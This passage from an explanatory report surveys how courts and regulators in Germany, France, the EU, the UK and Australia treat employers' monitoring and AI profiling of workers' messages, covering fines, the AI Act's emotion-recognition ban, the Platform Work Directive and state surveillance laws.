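German courts can also refuse to consider evidence from secret surveillance. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The developer admitted to some private work, including programming a computer game, but the court still held the dismissal invalid. It excluded the evidence because the employer had no concrete suspicion against him before it started recording. An employer that profiled everyone in the hope of finding misconduct would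 have similar difficulty using the evidence.

### What regulators have fined

France's regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million in December 2023. The company used handheld scanners to record items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, interruptions of one to ten minutes, and scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more. The CNIL objected to the precision of these measures and to the company keeping such detailed data for 31 days. Amazon rejected the findings and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

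In December 2024, the CNIL fined a property company €40,000. The company's software took regular screenshots and counted three to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity as idle time, which could lead to pay deductions. The company also continuously recorded video and sound of its employees. It had not carried out an impact assessment.

| Case | Closest feature to message profiling | Penalty |
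|---|---|---|
| H&M, Germany, 2020 | Personal profiles built from conversations | €35.3 million |
| Amazon, France, 2023 | Detailed records of individual activity | €32 million, appealed |
| Property company, France, 2024 | Screenshots that could capture private messages | €40,000 |
| Lombardy region, Italy, 2025 | Stored email metadata and browsing logs | €50,000 |
| Uber, Netherlands, 2026 | Automated decisions based on individual ratings | €825 million, appealed |

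The H&M case comes closest to behavioural profiling. Managers at a service centre in Nuremberg recorded what several hundred employees had told them about illnesses, holidays, family problems and religious beliefs. The company used these notes, along with performance records, to make decisions about people's jobs. In 2019, a technical error briefly made the notes visible across the company. Managers wrote these profiles, but the profiles would hardly have been more acceptable if a language model had written them.

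None of the five cases involved AI that inferred an employee's mood, loyalty or plans from messages. The cases are good evidence that regulators will punish excessive data collection and unfair decisions, but employers can only guess how a regulator would judge a score that predicts resignation from chat messages.

### The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't limit the ban to certain kinds of data, so its wording could cover software that infers anger from an email.

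The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret the ban more narrowly. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, and the guidelines apply the same limit to the ban for consistency. The ban therefore covers software that infers stress from an employee's voice or typing rhythm, but not software that infers it only from the words of a message. The guidelines give the example of software that analyses the tone of an article, which is far less troubling than scoring an employee's private chat.

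The Commission's interpretation may not be final. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding. The Court of Justice could follow the broader wording, and the Act's concern about the imbalance of power at work supports that reading. But the Act's preamble also discusses biometric data when it explains the ban, which supports the Commission's reading. For now, an employer that scores emotion from text alone would probably avoid the ban in the EU, while California's AB 1883 should prohibit the same software from January 2027.

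Sources disagree on whether the ban covers resignation forecasts, which infer an intention. The Commission's guidelines treat inferred intentions as part of the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that the ban seems to exclude them because Article 5 mentions only emotions. The disagreement matters only if the software uses biometric data, such as typing patterns.

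Where the ban applies, its exceptions are narrow. According to the Commission, "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, so an employer can't analyse voices for signs of a disgruntled insider. The medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing programmes or burnout detection. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but enforcement is highly fragmented, according to another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

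### High-risk duties from December 2027

The Act permits many other systems that monitor or evaluate workers but classes them as "high-risk". Vendors must test such systems, document them and design them for effective human oversight. Employers must keep logs, inform affected workers and their representatives before using a system, and assign competent people to oversee it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

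| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work | Applies since 2 February 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2025 |
| Duties for new high-risk systems that monitor workers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems already in use or on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Deadline for systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The third row could exempt a lot of software. A rolling profile changes every day, but recomputing a worker's baseline is not obviously a change in the system's *design*. A private employer could buy a product in November 2027 and use it for years before the duties applied. Replacing the product's keyword filter with a language model might well be a significant enough change to end the exemption.

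Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer, although a reviewer can take a system outside California's privacy rules on automated decisions. No system that profiles people can use the exemption for minor tasks. The draft's examples of monitored behaviour include employees' responsiveness, their interactions with colleagues and "employee risk profiling".

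But the draft also excludes systems that serve "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets, and insider-risk software could plausibly fit both descriptions. The case for excluding a tool is good if it only blocks suspicious file transfers, but much weaker if it also ranks employees as "disgruntled" or sends its scores to their managers. The draft also excludes monitoring that exists only to satisfy a legal duty, such as transaction logging at a bank, as long as the employer doesn't use it to judge performance. The Commission invited comments until 23 June 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), and the final wording could change which systems are excluded.

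### Stronger rules for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, contains the EU's clearest limits on profiling from messages. It covers people who work through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, including the genuinely self-employed. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive does not protect an accountant on a company payroll, even if the employer uses similar software.

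Article 7 prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives;
- collect data while the person is not working or offering to work;
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action;
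- infer sensitive facts such as health, religion, migration status or union membership.

The directive's ban on processing emotional data should also cover emotion inferred from text, because it doesn't depend on biometrics as the AI Act's ban does. Unlike California's SB 947, the directive bars a platform from predicting union activity even if the platform never acts on the prediction. The platform must also give workers a channel where they can talk to each other without it monitoring them.

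Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as three of the four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. France was still drafting its law. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft, although the Bundesrat, which represents its states, had called for one.

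Because of the delay, the bans have little practical effect in 23 countries. A worker generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive that the country has not implemented, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to act swiftly. The Commission can also ask the Court of Justice to fine them. Germany had to pay €34 million for implementing a whistleblower directive late. The GDPR still applies, as the Uber fine shows.

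### The proposal to cover everyone

In December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose similar rules for all workers. Its suggested directive would ban employers from processing private conversations or data about emotional states, and from predicting whether workers will exercise rights such as collective bargaining. A person would have to make any decision to hire, dismiss or discipline someone. Employers would also have to tell workers about algorithmic systems and consult their representatives.

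BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, argues that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing labour law already cover the risks, and that another law would add costs and legal uncertainty. A new law would overlap with existing rules on impact assessments, information duties and human review. It would overlap much less on message profiling, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifically bans analysing private conversations at work or inferring emotion from text.

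Parliament can't introduce the law itself. In December 2025, the European Commission began consulting unions and employers' organisations on a possible Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* page refers to "algorithmic management guidance". Guidance might satisfy employers who want clearer rules, but it could not create the new bans that Parliament wants.

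### The United Kingdom loosens one rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. It also remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so *Bărbulescu* still applies, but the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive do not. Separate regulations from 2018 let businesses intercept messages on their own systems for purposes such as detecting crime or checking standards, if they make all reasonable efforts to tell users.

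The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. It advises employers to choose the least intrusive method, tell workers clearly about the monitoring, and assess the risks first. Like the EDPB, the ICO considers consent usually unsuitable. It accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime that an open investigation would fail to uncover. The guidance is not law, but an employer that ignored it would find a complaint harder to answer.

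The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 from February 2026. An employer can now usually rely on legitimate interests to let software alone make a significant decision about a person, without contractual necessity, a specific law or explicit consent. The employer must still inform the person, let them object and provide human review on request. The stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, including data about health and union membership.

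Suppose an employer in Leeds used software that automatically denied a bonus to employees it scored as likely to resign. The employer might be able to justify the system under the new rule, though it would have struggled to do so under the old one. Under the new rule, an employee who thought the score was wrong would have to ask for a review. If the score relied on signs of depression in the employee's messages, the stricter conditions would apply.

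In its best-known order about workplace monitoring, the ICO told Serco Leisure in February 2024 to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The company had not offered them a clear alternative, although ID cards would have worked. An employer that analyses every message to find out who is unhappy could face the same objection, but the Serco order concerned biometric data and doesn't establish how the ICO would treat text analysis.

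### Australia's gaps

Australia's federal Privacy Act exempts private employers' handling of employee records when it relates directly to the employment relationship. This exemption could well cover performance profiles. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must describe in their privacy policies any significant decisions that software makes, or substantially helps to make, using personal information. The exemption may mean that employers don't have to disclose many of the decisions they make this way about employees.

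In 2019 the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, ruled that the exemption covers records an employer already holds, not the collection of new data. It found in favour of Jeremy Lee, a sawmill worker who had lost his job for refusing to scan his fingerprints, and said that the threat of dismissal would probably have invalidated any consent he gave. The ruling could help an employee who objects to new screen recording, but it is less useful against an employer that reanalyses an old email archive.

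In February 2025, an Australian federal parliamentary committee recommended classing AI used in employment decisions as high-risk. Most of the specific rules come from the states. New South Wales's Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 covers emails, internet use and other computer activity. Employers must normally give 14 days' written notice of the kind of surveillance, how it will work and when it will start. They also need a computer surveillance policy that employees know about and understand. Secret surveillance requires approval from a magistrate, who can grant it only for investigating suspected unlawful activity. The maximum penalty for secret surveillance without approval is A$5,500.

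An employer could comply with the notice rules and still build a rolling profile. In early 2026, the state parliament passed workplace safety amendments that address the risks of "digital work systems", including AI. When such a system allocates work, the employer must consider whether it creates risks through excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or excessive surveillance. Union officials can inspect relevant systems when they suspect a breach. The amendments could help workers who are stressed by constant scoring, but an accurate and unobtrusive resignation forecast might not create an obvious safety risk.

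Victoria has no equivalent law on computer surveillance by employers. Its Surveillance Devices Act restricts cameras and listening devices, especially in places such as toilets and changing rooms, but does little about software on a work laptop. In May 2025 a parliamentary committee recommended a dedicated workplace surveillance law. Employers would have to show that monitoring is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, notify and consult staff, and have a person review significant automated decisions. The law would cover Claire's counterpart in Melbourne, but it gives her no rights until the state parliament passes it.
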